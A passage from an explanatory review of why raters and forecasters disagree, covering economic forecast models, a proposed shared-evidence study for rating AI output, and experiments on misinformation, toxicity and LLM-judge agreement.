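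About half the forecasters leaned in each direction, some by as much as 1.4 percentage points at the longer horizons. The weight they gave the latest consumer price figures also varied. For forecasts three quarters ahead, the median weight was 35%, and some forecasters used only about 10%. For most of the six economic variables in the study, Manzan could reject the hypothesis that forecasters shared the same lean or the same weight in forecasts at least one quarter ahead.

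For several of the variables, forecasters with optimistic expectations also tended to interpret news optimistically. Part of this link may come from the method. If someone's forecasts are always higher than the published figures and their revisions average about zero, the model can fit this pattern only by assigning them an optimistic lean. But we would also expect the link if a single outlook shaped both their forecasts and their interpretation of news.

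The link can hide interpretation differences completely. The pessimist and the optimist in the growth example each kept half of their old view, so λ was 0.5. An analyst who saw only their forecasts would see that the gap had shrunk to three quarters of its original size and might conclude that λ was 0.75. The first part of the formula would then account for all the remaining disagreement, and the estimated interpretation variance would be zero.

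### A two-round study of raters

Nobody seems to have tried this whole method on ratings of AI output, though researchers have tested parts of it, such as sharing evidence between raters. A full study might work as follows.

1. Several people rate each item independently, and the software logs every document, test result and web page they open. Each rater gives a score, for example from 0 to 10 for the factual accuracy of an answer. Straight afterwards, they list any other facts they relied on, including things they already knew.

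2. The developer combines the logged evidence for each item into one file. The file contains the documents and facts but no scores, names or conclusions.

3. The developer randomly divides each item's raters into two groups. One group receives the file. The other, the control group, receives only the original item and whatever each rater had already found.

4. After the same delay, everyone rates the item again without seeing their first score.

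Asking for the list of facts after the first score is a compromise. Writing the list first might change the score, but raters who write it afterwards may leave out facts that don't support the score they gave. The automatic log helps with this, but it records only what raters opened, not whether they read it, so a short question about each important document would be useful.

The file should contain only what the raters knew or found. If the developer adds new research, the ratings may converge even if everyone started with the same information, because strong new evidence can outweigh differences in the raters' priors. That convergence would be useful to know about, but it wouldn't show that the raters had disagreed because they had different information.

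Facts that a rater supplies from memory need a source where possible. If a pharmacist writes that a dose is above the safe maximum, other raters who believe the claim will still disagree with those who don't, even though they have all read the same sentence. A link to the official guidance would remove most of the doubt about the claim.

The control group shows how much ratings change when the evidence stays the same. Without one, a developer might credit the new evidence with changes that would have happened anyway, for instance because raters think harder the second time. The small test mentioned earlier, in which people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, was in effect a control group with no treatment group.

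The control group also gives a baseline for Kandel and Pearson's test. When two raters score an item twice and only random noise changes their scores, the higher scorer will sometimes go up while the lower one goes down. If the noise is independent each time and there are no ties, this happens to about 8% of pairs whose underlying views are the same and about 25% of pairs whose views are far apart. Diverging pairs are therefore a sign of different interpretations only if they are more common among raters who saw the file than in the control group.

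The study needs many items. If five raters score one item and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 71% of the variance itself. Averaging over 200 items would reduce it to about 5%, or somewhat more if the same few people rate everything. A developer could therefore learn what usually causes disagreement on a type of task, but very little about any one item.

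### Working through the numbers

Suppose the variance of the scores, averaged over many items, is 4.0 in the first round (a standard deviation of 2 points). In the second round, it is 1.6 among the raters who saw the shared file. Suppose also that λ is 0.5 for everyone.

Earlier views then account for 0.5² × 4.0 = 1.0 of the remaining variance. The other 0.6 comes from different readings of the file. Dividing 0.6 by (1 − λ)², or 0.25, gives an interpretation variance of 2.4. So the raters would have disagreed more than they do now if they had relied on the file alone, because each has moved only halfway from their earlier view to their own reading of the file.

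Some of this variance is noise. To estimate how much, we can take the difference between each control rater's two scores. Both scores contain noise, so the variance of the differences is twice the noise in a single round. If the variance of the differences is 0.4, the noise is 0.2 per round. Removing it gives the figures on the right:

| | Ignoring noise | Removing noise of 0.2 per round |
|---|---|---|
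| Variance before | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Variance after | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| From earlier views | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| From readings of the file | 0.6 | 0.45 |

A little noise lowers the interpretation part by a quarter. The correction assumes that raters revise their underlying view rather than the number they wrote down. If they instead adjust the number they remember, the first round's noise carries over into the second, and earlier views then account for 1.0 and readings for 0.4.

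Noise also lowers the estimate of λ. The simplest way to estimate λ is to measure how strongly second scores depend on first scores among people rating the same item. If raters who start 2 points apart typically end 1 point apart, λ is about 0.5. But part of the first gap is noise that would have disappeared on a second rating even without new evidence. With the figures here, a true λ of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.475.

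This estimate of λ has the same problem as the growth example. If raters who liked an answer read the file as favourable to it, λ will look too high. Where the file contains a suitable number, a developer could use Manzan's method instead. For example, if a fact-checker found that 24 of 30 claims were correct, the developer could compare that 80% with a rater's first estimate of the share and see how far the rater's estimate then moved. Repeating this over many items would give each rater's weight and lean. Manzan required at least 36 forecasts per person at each horizon, so one or two items per rater would not be enough.

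The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same λ. If half the raters had a λ of 0.3 and half had 0.7, the variance of λ would be 0.04. With the uncorrected figures, if the average reading of the file matched the raters' average old view, the average squared distance between old views and readings would be 4.0 + 2.4 = 6.4, and differing weights would add about 0.26 to the new variance. If the average reading were 3 points lower than the average old view, the squared distance would rise by 9 and differing weights would add about 0.62, as much as the readings do. A developer who assumed equal weights would attribute all of this added variance to different readings.

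With noise removed, the variance in ratings fell 63%, from 3.8 to 1.4, after the raters saw the same file. If the file contained everything the raters knew, and the control group's variance stayed the same, this is a fair estimate of how much of the original disagreement came from differences in information. The remaining 1.4 all counts as interpretation under the definition used here, because the raters now have the same evidence. That includes 0.45 from how they read the file and 0.95 from their earlier views, which reflect their priors and how they interpreted what they had already seen. A developer who reported only the 0.45 as interpretation would leave out most of it.

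Sharing more evidence might not reduce the disagreement further. If raters read a second file in ways unrelated to how they read the first, the uncorrected variance would fall from 1.6 to 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.6 = 1.0. But if each rater leans the same way every time, it would stay at 1.6 after the second file, rise to 1.9 after the third and eventually approach 2.4, because their first impressions fade while their leans persist. Acemoglu and colleagues proved a related result, that people who are unsure what the evidence means can still disagree however much of it they share.

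In the survey that Manzan studied, forecasters made their last forecast after the government had published its first estimate, and by then they disagreed on almost nothing. Manzan could also compare forecasts with the true figures. For most variables, forecasters who had a strong lean or gave little weight to news were less accurate. Without a true value to compare ratings with, a study can show that two raters interpret evidence differently but not which of them is right.

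The averaging rule suits scores and estimates of a quantity. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains a serious error, raters give a probability, and log odds are simpler to use. The size of the change in a rater's log odds is the weight they gave the new evidence, so there is no λ to estimate.

### What can go wrong

*Some raters may already have the evidence.* Ana and Chloe both knew that the medical answer cited a study that didn't exist, but Ben did not. In a second round, Ben would learn this from the file and raise his log odds from −1.39 to 0.69, the same as Ana's. Ana and Chloe would not change their ratings, because the file contains nothing new to them. The variance of the three raters' log odds would fall from 0.75 to 0.43 because of Ben's change, and the remaining variance would come from Chloe's different interpretation. Without a log of what each rater had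 already seen, an analyst might think Ana and Chloe were ignoring the evidence.

With a log, the analyst can limit the measurement of revisions to raters for whom the evidence was new. But these raters may not be typical, because people who look up citations without being told to are probably more careful in other ways too, and might have reacted differently if the evidence had been new to them. Raters can also count their own evidence twice if they don't recognise it in the file, so the software should mark what each rater has already seen.

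*A rater may know something that isn't in the file.* Suppose the pharmacist knows that a dose is dangerous but doesn't think to write down the safe maximum. The pharmacist gives the answer a 2 in both rounds, while everyone else moves from 6 to 7 after reading the file. The study has failed to remove a difference in information, though the result looks like stubbornness or a different interpretation. Interviewing the raters who change their ratings least would catch some of these cases, and would be especially worthwhile when those raters change their ratings readily on other topics.

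*Raters may stick to their first answer because they gave it.* Psychologists call this anchoring. It raises λ and makes the remaining disagreement look more deeply rooted than it is. Hiding the first score helps a bit, but people can remember it. A better check is to give a third group the complete file at the start and have them rate only once. If their scores have a variance of 0.9 after removing noise, compared with 1.4 for people who rated twice, committing to a first answer probably explains much of the difference. The same thing could have happened to the forecasters. Someone who has published a growth forecast may not want to change it every month, and that reluctance would appear in the model as the influence of prior beliefs.

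Memory also makes the control group less useful. A control rater who remembers giving a 6 may give a 6 again to be consistent, which makes the noise look smaller than it is and the interpretation part look larger. A longer delay between ratings reduces this problem but gives raters more time to learn something new about the topic.

*Raters may copy one another.* If the file shows other people's scores, some raters will move toward the majority without finding the evidence persuasive. Suppose everyone ignores the documents and moves halfway to the average first score, so that the variance falls from 4.0 to 1.0. The formula gives the same result when λ is 0.5 and everyone reads the evidence identically, so the analyst would conclude that the raters all interpreted the evidence the same way.

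Removing the scores may not be enough to hide the raters' verdicts. A note that says "I failed this because the citation is fake" gives away the verdict, so the developer should shorten it to "the cited study does not exist". Even neutral notes can reveal the majority view if five list faults and only one lists strengths. To measure how much other people's verdicts sway raters, the developer could show another group the first-round scores without the evidence. If that group's ratings converge nearly as much as those of the people who read the file, the convergence is weak evidence that the raters first disagreed because they knew different things.

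## What experiments with shared evidence have found

Several research teams have varied how much evidence raters get and measured how much the raters disagreed. Most studied tasks other than rating AI output, such as judging news articles or online comments. Most also compared separate groups of raters with and without the evidence, which can show whether raters who have the evidence disagree less, but not how much each rater's judgment changed.

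Many of these experiments also gave raters context that none of them had before. This context replaces the raters' guesses, but adding it doesn't show whether they first disagreed because some knew more than others.

### Fact-checking with shared links

The experiment closest to sharing raters' own evidence is about misinformation. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had about 1,300 American crowdworkers rate how misleading about 370 news articles were, on a 1-to-7 scale. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions. Some workers only read the article. Others also searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group read up to four of those links, the ones most popular with liberals, with moderates, with conservatives and overall. In each condition, 18 liberals,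 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article.

Resnick and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between articles rather than between people rating the same article. It was 0.42 for workers who only read the article, 0.46 for those who searched and 0.51 for those who read the shared links.

The rise from 0.46 to 0.51 is the most useful for judging the effect of information differences, because both groups had outside evidence but only in one did everyone have the same evidence. The share of variance that came from people rating the same article differently fell from 54% to 49%. If the overall spread of ratings was similar in both groups, having different links accounted for about a tenth of the disagreement among people who had searched. The rest would include noise, background knowledge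 and interpretation.

Evidence did more to narrow the gap between political groups. The average ratings of liberals and conservatives correlated at 0.82 without research, 0.88 with individual searches and 0.90 with shared links. Even two groups with the same politics would not reach 1, because an average of 18 ratings contains some noise. Two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94 with individual searches, and the standard formula for averaging raters gives about 0.93 without research and 0.95 with shared links. Compared with these figures, the shortfall linked to politics was about 0.11 without research, 0.06 with individual searches and 0.05 with shared links.

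Part of the improvement from searching may come from who stayed in the study. Resnick and colleagues had to start 2,185 people on the search condition to get 622 who qualified, compared with about 1,550 for each of the other conditions, so those who remained may have been more careful than the other participants. This doesn't affect the comparison between reading the article alone and reading shared links, where the dropout rates were similar.

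The benefit also depended on the articles. One collection came from Facebook, whose software had flagged the articles as worth checking, and researchers had kept only those with a factual claim in the headline or opening. For the political articles in that collection, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.79 with shared links. In the other collection, made up of popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, it rose only from 0.83 to 0.85. Perhaps a link helps most when an article makes a specific claim that the link can confirm or refute.

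More agreement did not always mean better ratings. Resnick and colleagues also had four journalists research and rate the articles. When crowdworkers did their own searches, the average of about 15 of them predicted a journalist's rating as well as the average of three other journalists did. When crowdworkers were given shared links, even the average of 54 did not predict it as well. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links may have made the same mistakes. The journalists had also done their own searches, which may have given a slight advantage to the crowdworkers who did the same.

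### Toxic comments and the conversation around them

Much of the other research is about *toxicity*, meaning rudeness or disrespect that might drive people out of a discussion. The reply "Great argument!" looks harmless until you learn that the comment it answers called someone stupid.

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) compared how two groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. Three people in each group judged every comment, and the groups' combined labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, the label changed to toxic for nine of these and to non-toxic for four.

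That change is large relative to the number of toxic comments. Only 20 comments were called toxic by either group, and the two groups agreed on just 7 of them. But some of the 13 changes may be noise. Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not have a second group rate the comments without context, so they could not estimate how many.

Raters who saw the context agreed with one another about as much as raters who didn't. On a sample of 123 texts, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 with context and 0.72 without it. Context seems to have changed what raters thought of some comments without increasing agreement. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) describes a relabelling of 10,000 posts in which pairs of raters who saw the previous post agreed 92% of the time, though some of that agreement will be due to chance.

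Another experiment from 2021, by Menini and colleagues, used the same group of crowdworkers twice. They labelled about 8,000 tweets without context and again three months later with up to five earlier tweets. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, looked at why the majority label had changed on 12% of them. One of the three read all 1,070 of these tweets and gave each change a reason:

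| Reason for the changed label | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| The context was needed to judge the tweet | 55% |
| The first label was wrong even without context | 21% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so the choice was arbitrary | 14% |
| The context misled the raters | 10% |

By this count, new information properly explains only a little over half of the changes. At least some of the other changes would probably have occurred in a control group too. The sorting is the judgment of one person, who knew both labels.

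Context also moved labels in opposite directions in the two experiments. It made the Wikipedia comments look more toxic on balance, but 81% of the label changes for tweets were from toxic to non-toxic, often because the conversation showed that someone was swearing for emphasis. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), which reviews this research, calls the findings contrasting.

A more recent experiment, *ModelCitizens* (2025), suggests that whether context makes a post seem more or less toxic depends partly on whom the post is about. Context turned some posts about Muslims, women and Black people from harmless to toxic, while posts about other groups tended to change from toxic to harmless. For most groups, context also increased missed harm, where raters label a harmful post as harmless. It reduced missed harm for posts aimed at LGBTQ+ and Asian people, and *ModelCitizens* treats this as a sign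 that context can improve agreement for some groups. The experiment confirms that context changes labels, but still gives no reason to expect it to reduce disagreement in general.

### When more context increases disagreement

In some experiments, raters who saw more disagreed more. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied how people judge whether one statement follows from another. They first collected up to 50 ratings for each of 496 pairs of sentences. For about 20% of the pairs, the ratings formed two distinct clusters. For example, some raters thought the second sentence followed from the first, while others thought it might or might not.

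Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagreed because they were imagining different situations. They took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word with a related one. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw both sentences, and some saw the full paragraph around the original. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each rater's scores to have a variance of 1. The variance among people judging the same item rose with more context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

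In one example, raters mostly agreed that "boating" might or might not involve "picnicking". After they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group still thought it was possible.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default meanings for isolated words, but that when they read a paragraph they also draw on their knowledge of the world and their guesses about the writer's intentions. If so, shared text can make differences in private knowledge matter more. Knowing the canal gives some readers a reason to doubt the picnic, but that knowledge had no effect when the question was only about two words.

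Long texts are also harder to read, so some of the extra variance could be noise. Tired raters should give scattered answers rather than split into separate groups, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski measured how much better several clusters described the ratings than one. This measure rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was only 0.22 for paragraphs. The evidence for a real increase in competing interpretations is therefore good from words to sentences but weak from sentences to paragraphs.

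Later work on the same task describes some habits that could produce such camps. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) includes cases where a conclusion is likely but not certain. Drawing on that work, Jayaweera and Dorr describe annotators who accept a conclusion that adds a small, plausible detail and others who reject it because the detail isn't in the text. These annotators have different criteria, and a longer text may just give them more details to disagree about.

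In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separated a rater's own uncertainty from disagreement between raters. Each rater gave a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. Wide ranges meant raters were unsure, and ranges that overlapped less than chance would predict meant they disagreed. Crowdworkers used this method to judge the toxicity of 50 comments and the similarity of 50 pairs of words, with about five people rating each item in each condition.

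Context made people more certain of their ratings. On the 10% of items with the widest ranges, adding the previous comment reduced the average width by 25.7% for toxicity, and adding example sentences reduced it by 21.4% for word similarity. But across all items, context increased disagreement by 3.5% for toxicity and 2.1% for word similarity. Neither increase was statistically significant by Chen and Zhang's standard, so it is safer to conclude that context did not reduce disagreement. Two people who are unsure how toxic a comment is may both accept any rating from 2 to 6 out of 7. After reading the previous comment, one may settle on 2 to 3 and the other on 5 to 6.

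### What clearer rules and discussion can settle

Chen and Zhang also tried to reduce disagreement directly by having small groups of crowdworkers discuss disputed items and write guidelines for future raters, such as a rule that criticism of policies rather than people is not toxic. Different crowdworkers then rated the items using the guidelines. Disagreement fell by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity on the 10% of items with the most disagreement.

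Disagreement probably dropped because the guidelines gave those raters a common criterion. They had not taken part in the discussions and received no new facts about the items, so neither pressure from colleagues nor new evidence can explain the drop. Some of it may be a statistical effect, because items chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to show less the next time. But context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same items, so the guidelines probably had an effect of their own. The comparison used only five items per task.

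Chen and Zhang found that the guidelines did not significantly change disagreement across the full set of items. Some guidelines were too narrow to apply often, and some introduced new questions. For example, under a rule that words in a "natural progression" are more similar, raters must decide what counts as a progression. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines also made raters less sure of their own answers, perhaps because they had more to consider.

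Chen and Zhang cite earlier research in which discussion failed to resolve disagreements when context was missing. A study of recorded speech, *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), includes an example. Annotators agreed unanimously on only 66% of samples at first. After extensive discussion, they reached a consensus on all but one, a Spanish recording in which they could not tell whom or what the speaker was calling a monster.

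The annotators had not necessarily learned the facts they needed for all the others. In another sample, they could not tell whether the speaker was swearing as a joke, and they could not find out by talking to one another. People who must produce a single label can agree on a rule for doubtful cases, or accept someone else's label, without changing their minds about the case.

A recent study gives a clearer picture of what a discussion settled. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, worked with short corrections that users of the social network X write for misleading posts. Two of the authors judged whether a correction written for one post would also help readers of a post on another network, Bluesky. In a sample of 186 likely matches found by software, they agreed on 74.2%, with a kappa of just 0.30. They then discussed the 48 cases on which they had differed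 and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Whether the post made a factual claim or only expressed an opinion | 14 |
| A reading error, such as missing a key word | 13 |
| Other differences, including what or when the post was about, and background knowledge | 21 |

They resolved all 48 disagreements. The 13 reading errors are closest to noise, and the 14 disputes over opinion look like differences in criteria. The remaining 21 include differences in interpretation and differences in knowledge, which the published counts do not separate. Half of the disagreements involved just two corrections, so this sample can't show how common each cause is in general.

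The same two people had a kappa of 0.57 on their main set of 11,900 pairs. Most of those pairs were clear mismatches, while the smaller sample contained only close candidates. When a disagreement in the main set exposed a gap in the rules, they rewrote the rules and reviewed earlier cases. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but the final agreement partly reflects rules that did not exist when they first disagreed.

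Sorting labels without hearing from the raters gives a rougher answer. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, examined 300 labels for how one sentence relates to the next, for example as a cause or a contrast. In 65% of cases, no other rater had chosen the same label. Yung and colleagues attributed 31% of all the labels to ambiguity and 11% to error, so errors made up about a sixth of the unmatched labels. In Arora and colleagues' Community Notes sample, reading errors made up 27% of the disagreements. The tasks differ, but errors were also easier for Arora and colleagues to identify, because a rater who has missed a word can say so when a colleague points it out.

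### AI judges that agree until they look closer

AI judges can agree because they respond to the same surface features. Suppose two judges assessing a business plan both start with log odds of 0 that it is sound. Each adds 2 for its polished layout and confident tone, so both give it a probability of 0.88. They then learn that the business would be illegal. One subtracts 4 and ends at 0.12, while the other subtracts 0.5 and ends at 0.82. They had always differed in how much weight they would give a legal problem, but this didn't affect their ratings until they learned of one.

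*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judged a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. Under ordinary scoring, Claude gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9. The judges then had to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, which brought up a 2021 policy banning this kind of for-profit tutoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

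Song and colleagues say that Gemini was still rewarding surface features, but Gemini's comment praised the pitch for turning policy constraints into an advantage. Gemini may therefore have considered the ban but weighted it very differently, which would be a difference in interpretation.

Song and colleagues tested whether this happened more widely, using 100 writing tasks in English and Chinese. In the knowledge condition, each judge recalled facts about the subject, listed biases that might affect it, wrote its own scoring rubric and then gave a score. The average correlation between pairs of judges fell from 0.64 under ordinary scoring to 0.43 on texts written by the model DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by another model, Qwen3-235B.

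Two features of the experiment weaken this as evidence about shared knowledge. Each judge recalled its own facts, so the judges' evidence may have become less alike. Each judge also wrote its own rubric, so the criteria changed at the same time. Song and colleagues tested the effect of the rubrics separately. When each judge wrote its own, the correlation was 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 0.25 for Qwen's. When the judges used the same five headings but still wrote their own criteria under them, it rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

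When judges used the same headings, their agreement was 0.10 lower than under ordinary scoring for one model's texts and slightly higher for the other's. Most of the original drop in agreement may therefore have come from judges scoring different things. A cleaner test would give every judge the same facts and the same rubric.

The effect also varied by subject. The correlation rose by 0.22 for education and 0.27 for academic writing, and fell by 0.06 for literature. Song and colleagues argue that knowledge leads judges to apply common professional standards in subjects that have them, and otherwise brings out differences in taste. That is plausible, but each subject had only 12 to 19 tasks. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, because agreement fell by much more overall than in any of the subjects they name. A correlation across all subjects need not equal the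 average of the separate ones, but a gap this large is a reason for caution.

The judgments may still have been better even though agreement was lower. In a preliminary experiment, Song and colleagues trained one reward model on the ordinary preferences and another on the knowledge-based ones. Quality peaked after 400 training steps with the first model and held up until step 1,200 with the second. The experiment had no human ratings of the texts, so it could not show directly which scores were more accurate.

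### How the results differ by task

The studies used different measures, so an average of their results would be meaningless. The direction of each change is easier to compare.

| Question | What the researchers added | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this article misleading? (Resnick and colleagues) | Links other raters had found | Intraclass correlation | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Is this comment toxic? (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | Previous comment and title | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.72 | 0.70 |
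| How toxic is this comment? (Chen and Zhang) | Previous comment | Disagreement score | Baseline | 3.5% higher |
| Does this statement follow? (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski) | A paragraph instead of single words | Variance | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| How good is this text? (Song and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1) | Each judge's own knowledge and rubric | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Agreement rose clearly only for the news articles, where outside evidence could often show whether a claim was true. Raters can use a previous comment to see what someone was replying to, but they still have to decide how rude is too rude.

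If the same holds for AI output, sharing evidence should help most with questions such as whether a citation exists or whether code runs. For questions about tone, harm or overall quality, developers should still supply the context, because it can change the label, but they should not count on it to make raters agree. A clearer rule may do more to reduce disagreement, as it did for Chen and Zhang's most disputed items. Many ratings combine both kinds of question. Raters who score an answer's "helpfulness" may agree about its facts once they have checked them and still disagree about whether it was too long. A developer who wants to see the benefit of shared evidence should therefore ask for a separate score on each question.

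## Varying how much evidence raters get

Most of the experiments with shared evidence compared raters who had a piece of context with raters who didn't. Economists have studied forecasters across a much wider range of evidence, from two years before the end of the forecast year, when little information is available, to the last month, when most of the answer is public. How much the forecasters disagree at each stage offers a clue to why they disagree.

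### Forecasting the same year from different distances

*Why do forecasters disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) uses a monthly survey run by the firm Consensus Economics from 1991 to 2008. On average, 26 forecasters predicted US growth and inflation for the current calendar year and the next. Each year therefore received 24 rounds of forecasts, from 24 months before it ended to one month before.

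They argue that private information about the economy today fades in forecasts for the distant future. Suppose growth tends to return to a long-run average, and each month it keeps a share φ (phi) of its distance from that average. Then

expected distance from the average in h months = φ^h × distance today.

Patton and Timmermann estimated φ at 0.89 for growth. If private information leads one forecaster to think current growth is 1 point higher than another does, their forecasts for 24 months ahead should differ by only 0.89^24, or about 0.06 points. If the forecasts differ by much more, the forecasters probably disagree about the long-run average.

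The forecasters disagreed most when the end of the year was furthest away. The table gives the average standard deviation of their forecasts, in percentage points:

| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

If private information were the only cause, disagreement would approach zero at long distances. Patton and Timmermann therefore gave each forecaster a personal view of the long-run average:

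forecast = ω × personal long-run view + (1 − ω) × forecast from the data

ω = v / (k + v)

Here v is the expected squared error of the forecast from the data, and k is a constant. When the data predict poorly, v is large and forecasters rely more on their long-run views. The estimates for growth imply a k of about 0.30. Suppose two forecasters have long-run views of 2% and 3% but get the same forecast from the data. If v is 1, ω is 0.77 and their forecasts differ by 0.77 percentage points. If v falls to 0.04 as more of the year's data arrive, ω is 0.12 and their forecasts differ by 0.12 points, although neither has changed their long-run view.

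When Patton and Timmermann removed the differences in long-run views from the growth model, it fitted only the shortest horizons. Removing the differences in private information barely changed the fit. They also found that forecasters disagreed more about growth in recessions, which they attributed in their model to forecasters relying more on their long-run views.

The evidence is weaker for inflation. With an estimated φ of 0.981, 63% of a difference in private information would remain after 24 months, so private information could still matter that far ahead. A statistical test also rejected the inflation model, which predicted too little disagreement in the last few months. For both variables, the estimates of how much private information differed were very imprecise. The estimate for growth was zero, with a standard error of 2.3. The case for growth therefore depends mainly on private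 information fading, since the survey provides little evidence of how much of it forecasters had.

Patton and Timmermann also checked whether the same forecasters stayed optimistic from year to year, by sorting them into thirds each year. In growth forecasts made up to 12 months before the end of the year, forecasters in the most optimistic third had a 63% chance of staying there the following year, compared with 33% if positions were random. Those in the most pessimistic third had a 45% chance of staying there. For forecasts made further ahead, the chances were 66% for the optimists and 58% for the pessimists. Lasting differences in outlook would produce this pattern, but differences in the latest news probably would not.

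### Could information still explain it?

Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Disagreement*, showed that people can disagree about the distant future even if they share the same correct model of the economy and the same priors. In a survey of about 50 institutions with forecasts up to 11 years ahead, forecasters disagreed at every forecast horizon. They disagreed more about the central bank's interest rate years ahead than about next quarter's, even though anyone can look up the current rate.

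In Andrade and colleagues' model, the long-run average itself changes slowly, so a forecaster who sees a surprising growth figure has to guess how much of the change will last. Suppose two forecasters' measures of current growth differ by 1 point, and both treat a tenth of any surprise as permanent. Their estimates of the long-run average then move 0.1 points apart. This gap does not shrink as they forecast further ahead, because a permanent change has a φ of 1, and 1^24 is 1. An apparent difference in priors may therefore come from earlier differences in information.

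Andrade and colleagues fitted the model using disagreement only about one quarter ahead. The model then reproduced the average pattern of disagreement further ahead for growth, inflation and interest rates, but not how much long-range disagreement rose and fell over the years.

The model also can't easily explain permanent optimists, because all forecasters in it have information of the same quality and none has a permanent bias. Patton and Timmermann's repeat rates don't show whether differences between forecasters are permanent, since old errors can take more than a year to fade. They also plotted four forecasters' average positions across all the years, and some were consistently optimistic or pessimistic about the distant future. This is better evidence of lasting differences, but four selected forecasters are a small sample.

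*Disagreement Is Far*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, makes a simpler objection. It accepts that late-breaking news can't explain much of the disagreement, but points out that people may prefer different models because they have different big-picture information. For example, only one of two forecasters may have studied the inflation of the 1970s closely. Under the definition used here, that would be a difference in information if that forecaster could write down what they learned.

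### Disagreement when most of the answer is known

Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2020), in *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, studied forecasts of US inflation that banks, consultancies and others entered on Bloomberg's financial terminals between 2007 and 2014. They found that disagreement persisted even as the uncertainty resolved. An earlier version, *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (2018), reports that about 75 forecasters could change their forecasts at any time and see everyone else's, but only 40% to 50% made a change in a typical month.

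People who updated their forecasts in the same month disagreed less than the others, but they never fully agreed, even near the end of the year, when most of the monthly price figures that determine annual inflation were already public. Out-of-date forecasts therefore can't be the whole explanation for the disagreement.

Giacomini and colleagues then removed parts of their explanation to see which mattered. Outside the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, assuming that all forecasters had the same model made the fit to disagreement 347% worse, and assuming that everyone updated every month made it 89% worse. Both causes seem to matter, but "model" here covers anything that shifts a person's forecasts by a constant amount, including optimism, career incentives and lasting private information.

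In the crisis years, disagreement rose as news arrived, reaching its peak about 11 months before the end of the year. Giacomini and colleagues think forecasters had lost faith in their usual models. If so, more evidence increased disagreement because it made forecasters reconsider how to interpret evidence.

### Agreement based on old information

People can also agree because they all know too little. Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, worked out when this happens. In their main model, forecasters share the same model and the same long-run average, and each occasionally sees the true current value. As an observation gets older, its owner moves their forecast back toward the average. If one observation is m periods old and the other is g periods older, then

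expected squared disagreement = S² × ρ^(2m) × (1 − ρ^(2g)).

S² is the normal variance of the quantity, and ρ (rho) is the share of its distance from the average that it keeps each period. With S² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and a gap of two periods, they get these results:

| Age of the two observations | Error variance of each forecast | Expected squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 periods | 0.36 and 0.74 | 0.38 |
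| 4 and 6 periods | 0.83 and 0.93 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the forecasters know much less but agree much more. Shrestha and colleagues call this *stale consensus*. It requires the quantity to return to an average that everyone agrees on. If changes are permanent, older information makes both forecasts worse but doesn't bring them closer together. Patton and Timmermann's forecasters disagreed most when they had the least useful information. This is the opposite of stale consensus, and it fits the idea that they had different averages in mind.

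Shrestha and colleagues suggest that developers who use several AI agents together should record when each agent's information dates from. The same advice would help with AI judges. Two judges with old training data might agree that code is correct because neither knows that a function it calls has since been withdrawn.

*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), which tested a group of AI models on predicting price changes, gives another reason not to treat agreement as a sign of knowledge. The models' average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they agreed most and 21.1 points where they agreed least. Predicting no change gave similar errors in the same cases, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The models agreed more when prices were about to move less, and there was no sign that they were more skilful in those cases.

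### A ladder of evidence for ratings

A developer could apply Patton and Timmermann's idea by keeping the item fixed and giving raters more evidence in steps. At each step, raters would estimate the probability that an AI system's answer is free of serious errors. At the first step, they would see only the user's prompt, so they would have to predict the answer's quality.

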